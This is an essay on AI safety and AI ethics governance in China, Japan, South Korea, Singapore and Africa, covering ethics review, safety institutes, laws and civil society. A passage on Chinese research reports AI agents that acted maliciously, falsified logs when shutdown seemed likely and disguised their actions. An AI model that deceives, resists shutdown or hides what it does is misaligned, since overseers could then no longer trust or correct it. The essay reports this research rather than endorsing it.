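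## Who works on AI safety and AI ethics in China

China's official risk lists include both discrimination and loss of control, but different parts of the government deal with them. The science and industry ministries run ethics review, in which a committee examines a project before it starts. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides the standards committee TC260, which writes safety and security standards.

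The government offices share subjects, experts and a testing institute, and they don't behave like rivals, although their formal division looks like the one between AI ethics and AI safety. It is harder to tell whether people outside the government would form rival camps if they could organise freely.

### Ethics review before a project starts

In early April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the full text. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates ethics supervision for science as a whole, and MIIT, together with other departments, is responsible for AI.

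Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI must each set up an ethics committee. The draft required this only "where conditions permit", according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, but the final version has no such exception. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a suitable committee must use an outside service centre.

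Review is compulsory for projects that may endanger human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. It has up to four stages:

1. The project leader submits a plan covering the algorithms, data sources, funding and expected users, with a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. At least five members must attend, though two can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life.
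3. If the project is on a special list, a ministry or provincial authority convenes experts to review the committee's opinion, normally within another 30 days. The committee then makes its final decision on the basis of their advice.
4. The committee checks approved projects again, generally at least once a year, or every six months for those on the list. It can suspend or end a project if the risks change.

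The committee has to consider six criteria:

- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design are reasonable, and whether there are measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation".
- Controllability: whether the system can cope with extreme situations, whether users can guide it and intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
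- Transparency: whether the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and can explain how it works.
- Accountability: whether records make every stage traceable.
- Privacy: whether personal data has enough protection.

Officials treated fairness and control as parts of ethics. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), lists both as main subjects of the review, along with human well-being. This combination isn't particularly Chinese, since the six criteria are very close to the EU's seven requirements of 2019, with human oversight and technical robustness merged into controllability. Geopolitechs also describes the Chinese rules as broadly similar to Europe's, but with more emphasis on control and risk prevention.

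### Which projects need a second review

Three kinds of project are on the list for a second review by experts:

- systems that integrate people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

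This list doesn't fit either of the English-speaking camps very well. A program that ranks job applicants could discriminate against thousands of people and still fall outside all three groups. A model that helps chemists, but could also help someone make a nerve agent, might fall outside them too. The second group reflects the government's concern with political stability, which isn't a priority for AI ethics or AI safety in America. MIIT and the science ministry can change the list, so it may later cover more of either camp's concerns.

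A project may be able to skip the second review, by experts, if the service already needs government registration or approval under the rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and that process covers ethics.

The first review has a more basic weakness, because the committee belongs to the organisation whose project it examines. The measures require organisations to ensure that the committee can work independently, but the same organisations provide its staff, offices and money, so a company's committee could find it hard to stop a profitable product.

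MIIT began testing the system in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the pilot starts in provinces and provincial-level cities that have national pilot zones for the AI industry. These local governments are to refine local rules, help organisations set up committees, try out service centres and turn what they learn into technical standards. MIIT also wants a national network for monitoring ethical risks, and regular ethics courses. The choice of places with AI industry zones suggests that MIIT sees ethics review partly as a service to industry.

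### One subject in several offices

Xinhua gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the ethical risks behind the pilot. The Cyberspace Administration also deals with emotional dependence. In April 2026, it and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, meaning services that offer continuous emotional interaction. AI Safety in China reports that the regulation bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. A few days earlier, TC260 had listed the "security" of humanlike AI services among its priorities for the year. A teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot is therefore an ethical risk for one office and a security matter for another.

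MIIT also works on security and loss of control. In February 2026 it warned about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, through its vulnerability database. In May it joined the Cyberspace Administration and the economic planning agency to issue a policy on agents, described in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

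These overlaps could lead to disputes over jurisdiction, as they do in most governments. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly safety framework as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence through TC260. The regulator's own data and technology centre helped write the 2026 version, according to Xinhua. But two offices competing for influence over the same subjects are quite different from two communities that think each other's subjects are a distraction.

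### CAICT and the new safety working group

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, works on both sides of the official division. It has tested AI models for safety since 2024. *AI Safety in China* reports that CAICT expanded its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026. The original tests covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. The new version adds tests for AI agents, for sectors such as energy and finance, and for "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

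After the April measures, CAICT and a state standards institute announced plans to write supporting standards for ethics review, covering risk assessment, committees, service centres, procedures and the skills reviewers need. CAICT also said it would explore setting up a review centre, so it could examine one company's project for fairness and test another's model for deception.

CAICT's plans show that one institution can do both kinds of work, though possibly in separate teams. The tests for severe risks are also mostly still at the planning stage. In 2025 CAICT published results only on hallucinations and the security of models that write code. Its first results of 2026 were about agents running on personal devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark.

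Wei Kai, one of CAICT's experts, also helps to lead work on AI safety. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group devoted to the subject, WG9, with Wei as one of four vice-chairs. A broader group on emerging technology, which also covered quantum computing, had handled it before. WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

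AI safety experts in China are to some degree a separate group from AI ethics experts, and many of them come from cybersecurity and policing. Few of the Americans and Britons in the safety camp have that background. The other three vice-chairs of WG9 come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a centre that evaluates information security. TC260's six priorities for 2026 include agents, safety barriers for models and the protection of personal information, but not discrimination.

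### Xue Lan and the association that represents China abroad

China also has an organisation for AI safety in the narrower sense. In February 2025 several leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. They called it China's version of the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is a study of the association based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

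The China AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua University. Its members include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't seem to test models itself, though some of its members do.

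The association concentrates on catastrophic risk more than many recent institutes elsewhere, which often deal with privacy, bias or harmful content. It grew out of the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Their cause gained standing in China when prominent Chinese figures attended the British summit on AI safety in 2023 and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Singer and colleagues call the association a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophe, and also suspect that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

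This history is the best evidence that China has a safety community with its own cause. But its leaders are establishment figures. They include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. People with this kind of access have little need to campaign publicly against other experts.

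Even the association has to consider economic growth as well as safety. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety, while its English name reverses the order. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industry. If they are right, disagreement within the association is most likely to be between members who want faster development and members who want more caution, and neither group is an ethics camp.

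Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body that China has proposed, to replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

### Zeng Yi and the five families of risk

Xue also contributed to a study of advanced AI for the World Internet Conference, which holds a yearly summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the programme behind the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They had also led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The new study came out at the November 2026 summit, which about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended, according to *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会成果丰硕* (夏, 2026).

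Other contributors included CAICT's Wei Kai, UNESCO's regional office, Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and two people from SaferAI, the European group that campaigned for strict enforcement of the AI Act. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng co-wrote, divides the risks into five families.

| Family of risk | Main examples | Evidence and harm so far |
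|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Fraud, cyberattacks, access to dangerous knowledge | Many incidents, rising quickly; substantial harm |
| Information integrity | Deepfakes, false and misleading content | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | Failures and overreliance in health care, finance or energy | Growing harm, with potentially significant effects |
| Social cognition and structure | Jobs, education, unequal opportunities, loss of independent judgment | Limited harm now, building up over time |
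| Catastrophic and existential | Loss of control, deception, self-replication | Evidence mainly from tests and experts; some harm emerging; consequences could be severe |

The first three families are the most pressing today. But Zeng and his co-writers recommend basing the response on both how urgent a situation is and how far-reaching or permanent the damage could be, so they don't simply put catastrophic risk last. Frequent but limited harm, such as fraud, calls for a fast reaction. Slow effects on jobs or schools call for long-term monitoring. If a danger is both urgent and hard to reverse, developers should test for it before release and keep the means to shut the system down.

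This lets them take a strong position on superintelligence while calling fraud more pressing. They write that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that it can control such a system, and that research which could lead to one should proceed cautiously until there is adequate safety and control. Many people in the English-speaking safety camp would agree, but Europe's ethics councils have said nothing comparable.

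The study gives less attention to AI ethics. It includes unequal opportunities in the fourth family, whose present harm it calls limited, and gives discrimination no family of its own. Researchers who study biased software would probably object that people are already losing jobs and medical care because of it. The study's treatment of work is also rather cautious. It cites Bank of Korea figures showing that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 in four years, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI, but acknowledges that the bank could not isolate AI's effect.

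The claim that incidents are rising quickly rests partly on unstable numbers. In 2025 Zeng's programme put the number of recorded incidents in 2024 at over 7,900. A year later it put the 2024 total at about 2,700, including hazards. Both figures come from the OECD's monitoring of media reports. Changes in collection methods can affect the totals, according to the later study, and the difference between the two figures suggests that the effect may be large.

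Like the EU's guidelines, the study is limited as evidence about camps because it is a consensus text for an official gathering. It carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country, and some of its many listed contributors only sent comments. It does show that Chinese safety specialists, officials' advisers and companies are willing to put their names to a document that presents both job losses and human extinction as serious concerns.

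### Concordia AI and the technical researchers

Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, is the organisation in China that most resembles the safety groups in English-speaking countries. It writes about frontier risks (those of the most advanced models) and follows what Chinese experts say about them. It also works with British and American institutions. It co-hosted an unofficial workshop on AI crises alongside the 2026 Munich Security Conference with Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab.

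Its database of technical AI safety research has over 700 papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025, an average of about 22 a month. That is a substantial field, but writing a safety paper doesn't make someone part of a movement. Much of the newer work that AI Safety in China describes comes from ordinary universities and companies.

For example, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile gave AI agents tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some falsified logs when shutdown seemed likely. Better reasoning didn't reduce the misbehaviour, but changed it from strategic deception to open rule-breaking with excuses. A team at Fudan University found that weak agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their actions.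 These subjects are central to AI safety, and the researchers may have no connection with Concordia AI.

Concordia AI itself has worked in more than one field and does not seem to keep its distance from AI ethics. It joined TC260's WG9 in 2026. It contributed a section on bioethics and biosecurity to a book organised by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One of its managers co-wrote a survey of AI agents for FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability. Concordia AI also spoke at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together.

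### Public disagreement and restricted advocacy

Chinese experts disagree publicly about AI. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed comprehensive AI laws, while two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against such a law. One said conditions were "not ripe", and the other called systematic legislation inadvisable. The dispute is about whether a broad law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

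The proposals don't divide along ethics and safety lines either. The draft from Nanjing University would ban both large-scale unlawful discrimination and the use of AI for terrorism. It would also give rights to people affected by AI and limit how the state uses the technology. The other two groups, whose members increasingly overlap, have recently focused more on loss of control and other extreme risks. So scholars can raise both sets of concerns, at least when advising lawmakers.

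The government has also adopted some criticism of technology companies. In November 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned in Wuzhen that ordinary workers could become trapped in systems if algorithms were optimized only for efficiency, as Taiwan's United Daily News reported. The ethics measures mention algorithmic exploitation, and Geopolitechs describes related audits of ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms, whose algorithms must allow a human to override them. These rules may help drivers and couriers, but they don't give them a way to campaign on their own behalf.

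The main objection to the idea that China has no rival camps is that an open quarrel needs independent organisations. According to a translator's note in CSET's translation of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, Chinese "social organizations" are voluntary non-profit bodies that must register with the government and are overseen by either the Communist Party or a state body. All of them are therefore at least partly official. Many of the American researchers and campaigners who attacked the pause letter in 2023 worked under no such supervision.

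The restriction probably affects AI ethics more than AI safety, because people who warn that a model may escape human control are asking for more control, which the government also wants, whereas people who object to police surveillance, censorship or the treatment of workers may be criticising the government itself. China could therefore have a visible safety community and a supervised form of ethics, but no independent ethics camp for the safety community to quarrel with. If so, the lack of conflict between the two fields would partly reflect limits on who is allowed to organise.

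One public conflict in 2026 fits this explanation. A leading international AI conference barred certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list, and Chinese scientific bodies announced boycotts. In April, sixteen Chinese scientific societies issued an initiative on AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, the societies made security the baseline for research and condemned "technological hegemony". By fairness, they mostly meant fairness between countries. Chinese researchers can evidently be confrontational in public, but here they were confronting foreigners, with official approval.

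Restrictions can't explain everything, however. European officials have produced much the same combination of shared institutions and mixed criteria for ethics review, even though people there can organise freely. A lack of open attacks in Chinese academic papers would mean little too, since they are also rare in English-language papers. In America and Britain the quarrel took place mostly in the press and on social media, where Chinese censorship is most likely to hide a similar one.

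## Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Censorship may hide a quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety in China, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of a visible quarrel in Japan or South Korea, where campaigners can criticise the government publicly. South Korean campaigners often complain that the state promotes AI and barely regulates it, and they want stricter rules for both discriminatory software and very powerful models. Officials in Japan and Singapore also combine the two sets of concerns, but their documents are much less informative about relations between ethics and safety advocates outside government.

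### Fairness and privacy in Japan's definition of AI safety

In 2019 the Japanese government adopted seven principles for AI, which Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* reproduces. They are human-centred AI, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. Most of these would fit within AI ethics, but the government also made innovation a principle. The drafters also wanted society to digitise all information in a form that AI could analyse, which is somewhat at odds with the principle of privacy.

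Japan promoted this approach abroad through the Hiroshima AI Process, which began at the 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima, according to Washinmura's *Establishment of an AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration* (2026). Japan led the process and compiled its international guiding principles for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The government also set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), which published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024.

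The institute's definition is unusually broad. Japan AISI's *Vision Paper* repeats it in English. AI safety is a state in which, on a human-centred view, four conditions hold:

- safety and fairness, to reduce the risks to society from using AI
- privacy, to prevent the improper use of personal data
- security against dangers such as outside attacks on weak points in a system
- transparency, so that people can check a system and get appropriate information about it.

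Fairness and privacy are therefore part of AI safety in Japan rather than a separate field. This is clearer in Japanese, because the institute uses the English loanword *sēfuti* for the whole and the ordinary Japanese word for safety, *anzensei*, for one part of it. The risks to society include psychological and economic risks as well as physical ones.

The definition doesn't include loss of control, although loss of control could create a physical risk. A company could work on every item in the definition without asking whether its model might resist being switched off. The English-language safety abstracts in Silva's study seldom mention harm to people, but we can't tell from an official definition whether Japanese researchers do the same.

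The definition draws partly on foreign work. In a newer Japanese summary, Japan AISI lists the guide's main sources, including Japan's own guidelines for business, an American risk management framework and a Singaporean catalogue of tests for language models. Below the definition, it cites the British government's introduction to its AI Safety Institute. The American framework also lists fairness as a quality of trustworthy AI.

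Japanese engineers have used the word "safety" in a similarly practical way. *AnswerCarefully* (2025) is a set of 1,800 questions that a language model should handle with care, each with a reference answer. The researchers took their risk categories from English-language collections but wrote the questions by hand to fit Japanese society. Training a Japanese model on the set made its answers safer without making it less useful in general. The researchers also tested 12 Japanese models on the set. Safety here mostly means giving appropriate answers, which puts the work somewhere between content moderation and alignment training.

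Japan AISI presents safety as a condition for spreading AI successfully. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* calls safety a "prerequisite" for rapid progress in AI to contribute to the sustainable development of society. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 has the same priorities. It mainly encourages research and use, and it sets no fines for unsafe or unfair systems. Japan's government has clearly chosen promotion over regulation. It is harder to tell from laws and official guides how strongly Japanese campaigners or scholars object.

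### From Iruda to South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea had an AI scandal well before ChatGPT. In January 2021 the start-up Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman student, weeks after releasing it. Iruda had made hateful remarks about minorities, and the company had trained it on people's private messages. Both complaints belong to AI ethics rather than to worries about machines escaping human control.

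South Koreans had objected to the misuse of personal information long before the complaint about private messages. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's interview *AI Governance and Information Rights (Part 1)* (2026), Yeo-kyeong Chang, who runs the Institute for Digital Rights, traces her movement to 1990, when a soldier named Seok-yang Yoon revealed floppy disks containing military surveillance files on civilians. The case led to a lawsuit, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised citizens' rights over their personal information. Activists founded the Korean Progressive Network Center, known as Jinbonet, in the same year. South Korea's critics of AI therefore have their own origins in the struggle against military rule, and didn't need to import the American field of AI ethics.

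South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act after the Iruda affair and the arrival of ChatGPT, and the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its article headings, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), indicate its priorities. The chapter on developing the technology and its industry has 17 articles, and the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten. The ethics chapter covers ethics principles, company ethics committees, transparency, safety and the assessment of systems that affect people's rights. South Korea thus placed its safety duty for powerful models under the heading of ethics.

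### High-impact systems and the computing threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act has one set of duties for "high-impact" AI and another for "high-performance" AI. A third set requires transparency, for example about AI-generated content. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes this set as a separate track.

| | High-impact AI | High-performance AI |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Use in a listed area, with possible serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights | Training with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, and meeting further criteria set by the minister |
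| Articles | 33 to 35 | 32 |
| Main duties | Protecting users, human oversight, keeping records, trying to assess the effect on fundamental rights | Managing risks and protecting users throughout the system's life |
| Example | A small program that ranks job applicants | A very large general-purpose model |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from the decree that fills in the details of the Act. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* quotes the rule from the draft, and the government said in December 2025 that it would adopt the decree largely as drafted, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The number refers to all the calculations in training added together. (Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes it as operations per second, which would be a measure of speed and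 is a mistake.)

The Korean training-compute threshold is ten times the European one. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed a systemic-risk model in the EU but would trigger no safety duties under Article 32 in South Korea. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials presented South Korea as the first country to set legal safety requirements for the most advanced systems. That claim is hard to accept, since the EU's AI Act already contained such duties.

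The law's high-impact rules cover concerns associated with both AI ethics and AI safety. According to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026), the high-impact areas include hiring, loans and criminal investigation, where people worry about discrimination, as well as nuclear power, drinking water and medical devices, where an error could kill. The computing threshold looks like a safety measure, but one system can be subject to both sets of rules. For example, both could apply if a bank used a very large model to decide on loans.

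Companies decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry if they aren't sure. By September 2026 the ministry had received only about ten requests. Many companies seem to have either not looked closely or answered the question in their own favour. Clear rules could also explain the low number, but that seems less likely because the ministry was already rewriting its guidelines to make them more specific.

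### Rights groups that asked for stricter safety rules

On 21 December 2025 the National Human Rights Commission of Korea published its objections to the draft decree. Eight days later, fifteen organisations, including unions, lawyers' groups, consumer groups and the Institute for Digital Rights, supported the commission's objections in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*.

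Several of the objections are typical of AI ethics. The decree protected users but not "affected persons" such as job applicants, patients and people applying for loans. This matters because an applicant may never use the software that rejects them. The commission also wanted emotion recognition in schools and workplaces to be classed at least as high-impact AI, and it opposed letting the heads of the intelligence service, the police and the defence ministry exempt systems from the law by citing national security.

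The commission's fourth point, on safety, was that the computing threshold should be lowered from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, the European level, partly because no system in South Korea had reached the higher figure. A human rights body and 15 campaigning organisations thus asked in the same document for more safety duties for powerful models and for protection for loan applicants.

In June 2025 five civil society groups had already proposed measures on AI safety, unemployment, personal data and compensation for harm in a single statement, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025). Companies had spoken of a "golden opportunity" to develop AI. Jinbonet, writing for APC, an international association of civil society networks, responded that South Korea might miss its golden opportunity to govern AI safely.

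These documents are better evidence than an official guideline because no ministry asked the groups to combine the two subjects. They show that Korean rights groups don't regard rules for powerful models as a distraction, which was the central accusation in the American and British quarrel. But the groups may have asked for a lower threshold mainly because it would bring more companies under the law, rather than because they feared human extinction.

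### Promotion against regulation in South Korea

The sharpest Korean dispute is about how much to regulate AI. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Sangeun Lee, 2025) describes a debate between people who said the decree left AI "effectively unregulated" and people who thought the rules would damage competitiveness. The software industry association BSA asked the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which contain the duties on transparency, safety and high-impact systems. Because the request covered both ethics and safety rules, supporters of either had a reason to oppose it together.

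The ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and postponed fines, a compromise that probably helped industry more than the campaigners. Yang, a labour researcher, concludes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) that the Act mixes Europe's emphasis on rights with America's emphasis on industry, and leans towards industry. Yang also found nothing in the Act on social security, where AI may help decide who gets support.

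The government openly aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), a plan for 2026 to 2028, has twelve areas of strategy, including computing infrastructure, AI for defence, regulatory reform and an "AI basic society", the government's term for sharing the benefits widely. When calls to slow AI development spread in September 2026, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that South Korea was in no position to slow down.

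Chang criticises industry ministries for making decisions that belong to social policy. The government has proposed care robots for old people at home, partly to save public money on nursing homes and partly to build up a robotics industry. Chang asks whether the robots would improve care, and complains that the health ministry had little influence. She also says groups representing citizens and workers had very few seats on the strategy committee. When workers at Hyundai raised concerns about humanoid robots in its factories, the president criticised their union.

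The budget supports her general point. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov’t barely dips toe*, only two of the government's 533 AI projects for 2026 directly addressed possible harm. One runs a platform where people can report problems and the other studies social risks. Together they received about 1.4 billion won out of 9.9 trillion, or 0.014%. The count is probably too strict. A ministry official, discussing the following year's proposed budget, said it would include more such projects if work on safety and reliability were counted. But even if the share were many times higher, it would still be very small.

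A social scientist told the newspaper that Korean research on the risks of AI struggles for funding because people think it gets in the way of industry. If so, Korean researchers who study bias and those who study dangerous models are short of money for the same reason, rather than because they compete with each other for it.

Lawmakers are still proposing additions to the Act that address both safety and ethics. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) describes nine amendments proposed between 22 June and 3 August 2026. A bill from the conservative People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another, from the left-wing Progressive Party, would extend the high-impact rules to software that assigns work and manages staff. These two bills don't conflict, so parliament could pass both. Other bills would restrict the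 permissions of AI agents or relax the labelling of AI-generated content.

There is one hint of a conflict between rights and safety. In September 2026 twelve lawmakers led by Cha Ji-ho of the governing Democratic Party proposed a bill to let people use public AI services without discrimination and demand an explanation or review of an AI decision. ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as filling gaps in an Act designed around industry, technology and safety. This description groups safety with industry and treats citizens' rights as what the Act lacks. But the sponsors wanted to supplement the Act, and there is no sign that they wanted to weaken its safety rules.

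The South Korean government's ethics principles, announced in August 2026, won't settle any of this, because they have no legal force. Experts told Lee Gyu-lee that the principles were closer to a broad declaration of values than to enforceable rules (*Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, 2026). Metzinger had made much the same complaint about Europe's guidelines.

### The Singapore Consensus and its contributors

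Singapore has used its position between America and China to bring AI safety researchers together. It held its first international scientific exchange in April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026, which led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, organised the work with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in 2023. The 14-member steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed, as did people from the Japanese and Korean safety institutes.

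The agenda covers loss of control, including models that recognise when someone is testing them and people slowly handing economic and political influence to machines. It also calls for research on AI's effects on labour, inequality, privacy, mental health, education and market concentration, and describes such research as greatly under-emphasised. It recommends that this work consider people whom researchers usually overlook, including the 6.8 billion who don't use generative AI.

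For the first time, the paper has a separate part on "societal resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, alongside those on risk assessment, development and control. It justifies the change by citing harm that is already happening, such as sexual deepfakes, which 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had made of them in the past year.

The contributors included a few people whom Americans would place in AI ethics, most obviously Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, known for her work on algorithmic bias. The report also cites Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, two prominent critics of the AI industry, on benchmarks and audits. But the organisers and most of the best-known contributors come from AI safety or AI companies, so the agenda mainly reflects safety researchers widening their own field. They treat inequality as an effect to measure and leave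 out policy research. People who think the problem is who owns the technology would find little in the agenda to work on.

The document also has an economic purpose. The contributors write that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption, and that trust would give "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". Singapore's government can support this without choosing between promoting AI and regulating it, because better tests are supposed to serve both. Promotion is therefore the most visible concern in Singapore too, but an international research agenda is not evidence of what Singaporeans themselves argue about.

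### Agreement, small numbers and government committees

Government committees are a plausible reason for the lack of open dispute between AI ethics and AI safety in Japan and Singapore. In April 2026, for example, Japan AISI issued a guide to safety in health care, developed with industry. According to JaDHA (2026), an alliance of digital health companies, the medical start-up Ubie led the alliance's part of the work. People who meet in such working groups have practical reasons to be polite, and those who think the whole approach is mistaken are unlikely to join.

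Japan has a small organisation devoted to alignment, the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), and scholars who study the social effects of AI. The official guides don't show whether the two groups argue, cooperate or never meet. Several members of the Singapore AI Safety Hub contributed to the Consensus. They are listed alongside Chowdhury, which is evidence that they were willing to join the same project, but not that they discussed their differences.

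Committees can't explain the Korean case, because campaigners there complain that the government excluded them. In March 2026, environmental, women's and digital rights groups formed a coalition called AI Civil Action to organise their own response to the AI Basic Act. These groups had the independence that Chinese social organisations lack, and they used it to oppose the science ministry and industry.

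The small number of people working on these issues in South Korea probably matters more. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights (Part 2)* acknowledges that digital justice has not yet become a broad movement there. The psychologist Hahn So-won told the Korea JoongAng Daily that research on the risks of AI was only beginning and that much of it dealt with ethics. If few Koreans outside the government's safety institute work on loss of control, rights campaigners have hardly anyone to argue with. They seem to agree with safety researchers about rules for powerful models, and they have not yet had to compete for attention with a large, well-funded safety movement, as their American counterparts did in 2023.

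## Policy communities in Africa, Latin America and India

Africa, like South Korea, has few AI safety researchers, but some of them co-write papers with specialists in rights and inequality. The more visible disagreement in Africa is about development. Governments hope AI will make their countries richer, while critics warn that it will exclude people who are already poor. Latin America and India have versions of the same argument, though there is less evidence of this. Grouping these regions together as the Global South, or the "Global Majority", can easily hide how much they differ.

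### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, is primarily a plan for development. The Union lists fifteen areas for action. The first is governance and regulation, and the next four promote the use of AI in public services, in priority sectors such as farming and health, in private companies and in start-ups. Datasets and computing power come sixth, followed by reliable information. Ethical principles are tenth, and technical standards for safety and security are eleventh.

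The Union doesn't explicitly present this order as a ranking, and its summary of five broader focus areas puts dealing with risks second, ahead of infrastructure. But the Union considers electricity, broadband, data centres and computing power necessary for almost everything else, and it worries about an "AI divide" between Africa and the rest of the world.

The strategy's summary of risks begins with biased data and discrimination against women, migrants and people with disabilities. It then covers job losses and the effect on indigenous knowledge, followed by disinformation, surveillance, cyber threats and deepfakes. The strategy received technical support from UNESCO, whose own recommendation on AI ethics leaves out long-term catastrophic risk.

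The Union also asked for a yearly conference on AI safety and security, African-led research into short-, medium- and long-term risks, and regulation of "advanced and complex" systems. Earlier, in 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had called on member states to maintain human control over AI and proposed making this a human rights principle. Keeping people in charge of automated decisions is a more modest aim than controlling a machine more intelligent than they are, but the Commission's call shows that rights lawyers as well as engineers can work on control.

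The African Union supports its case for AI's benefits with some unreliable figures. It quotes an estimate that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, or 6% of its GDP. If both figures were right, Africa's economy would be worth $25 trillion, many times its real size.

### An African agenda for AI safety

African researchers have gone much further into safety than the Union. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, define the field as work on ethical, social, economic and environmental harm as well as technical failures and existential risks. They group Africa's risks under the three headings of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025:

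- Malicious use includes police facial recognition, election disinformation, sexual deepfakes of women and the use of cloned voices for mobile-money fraud.
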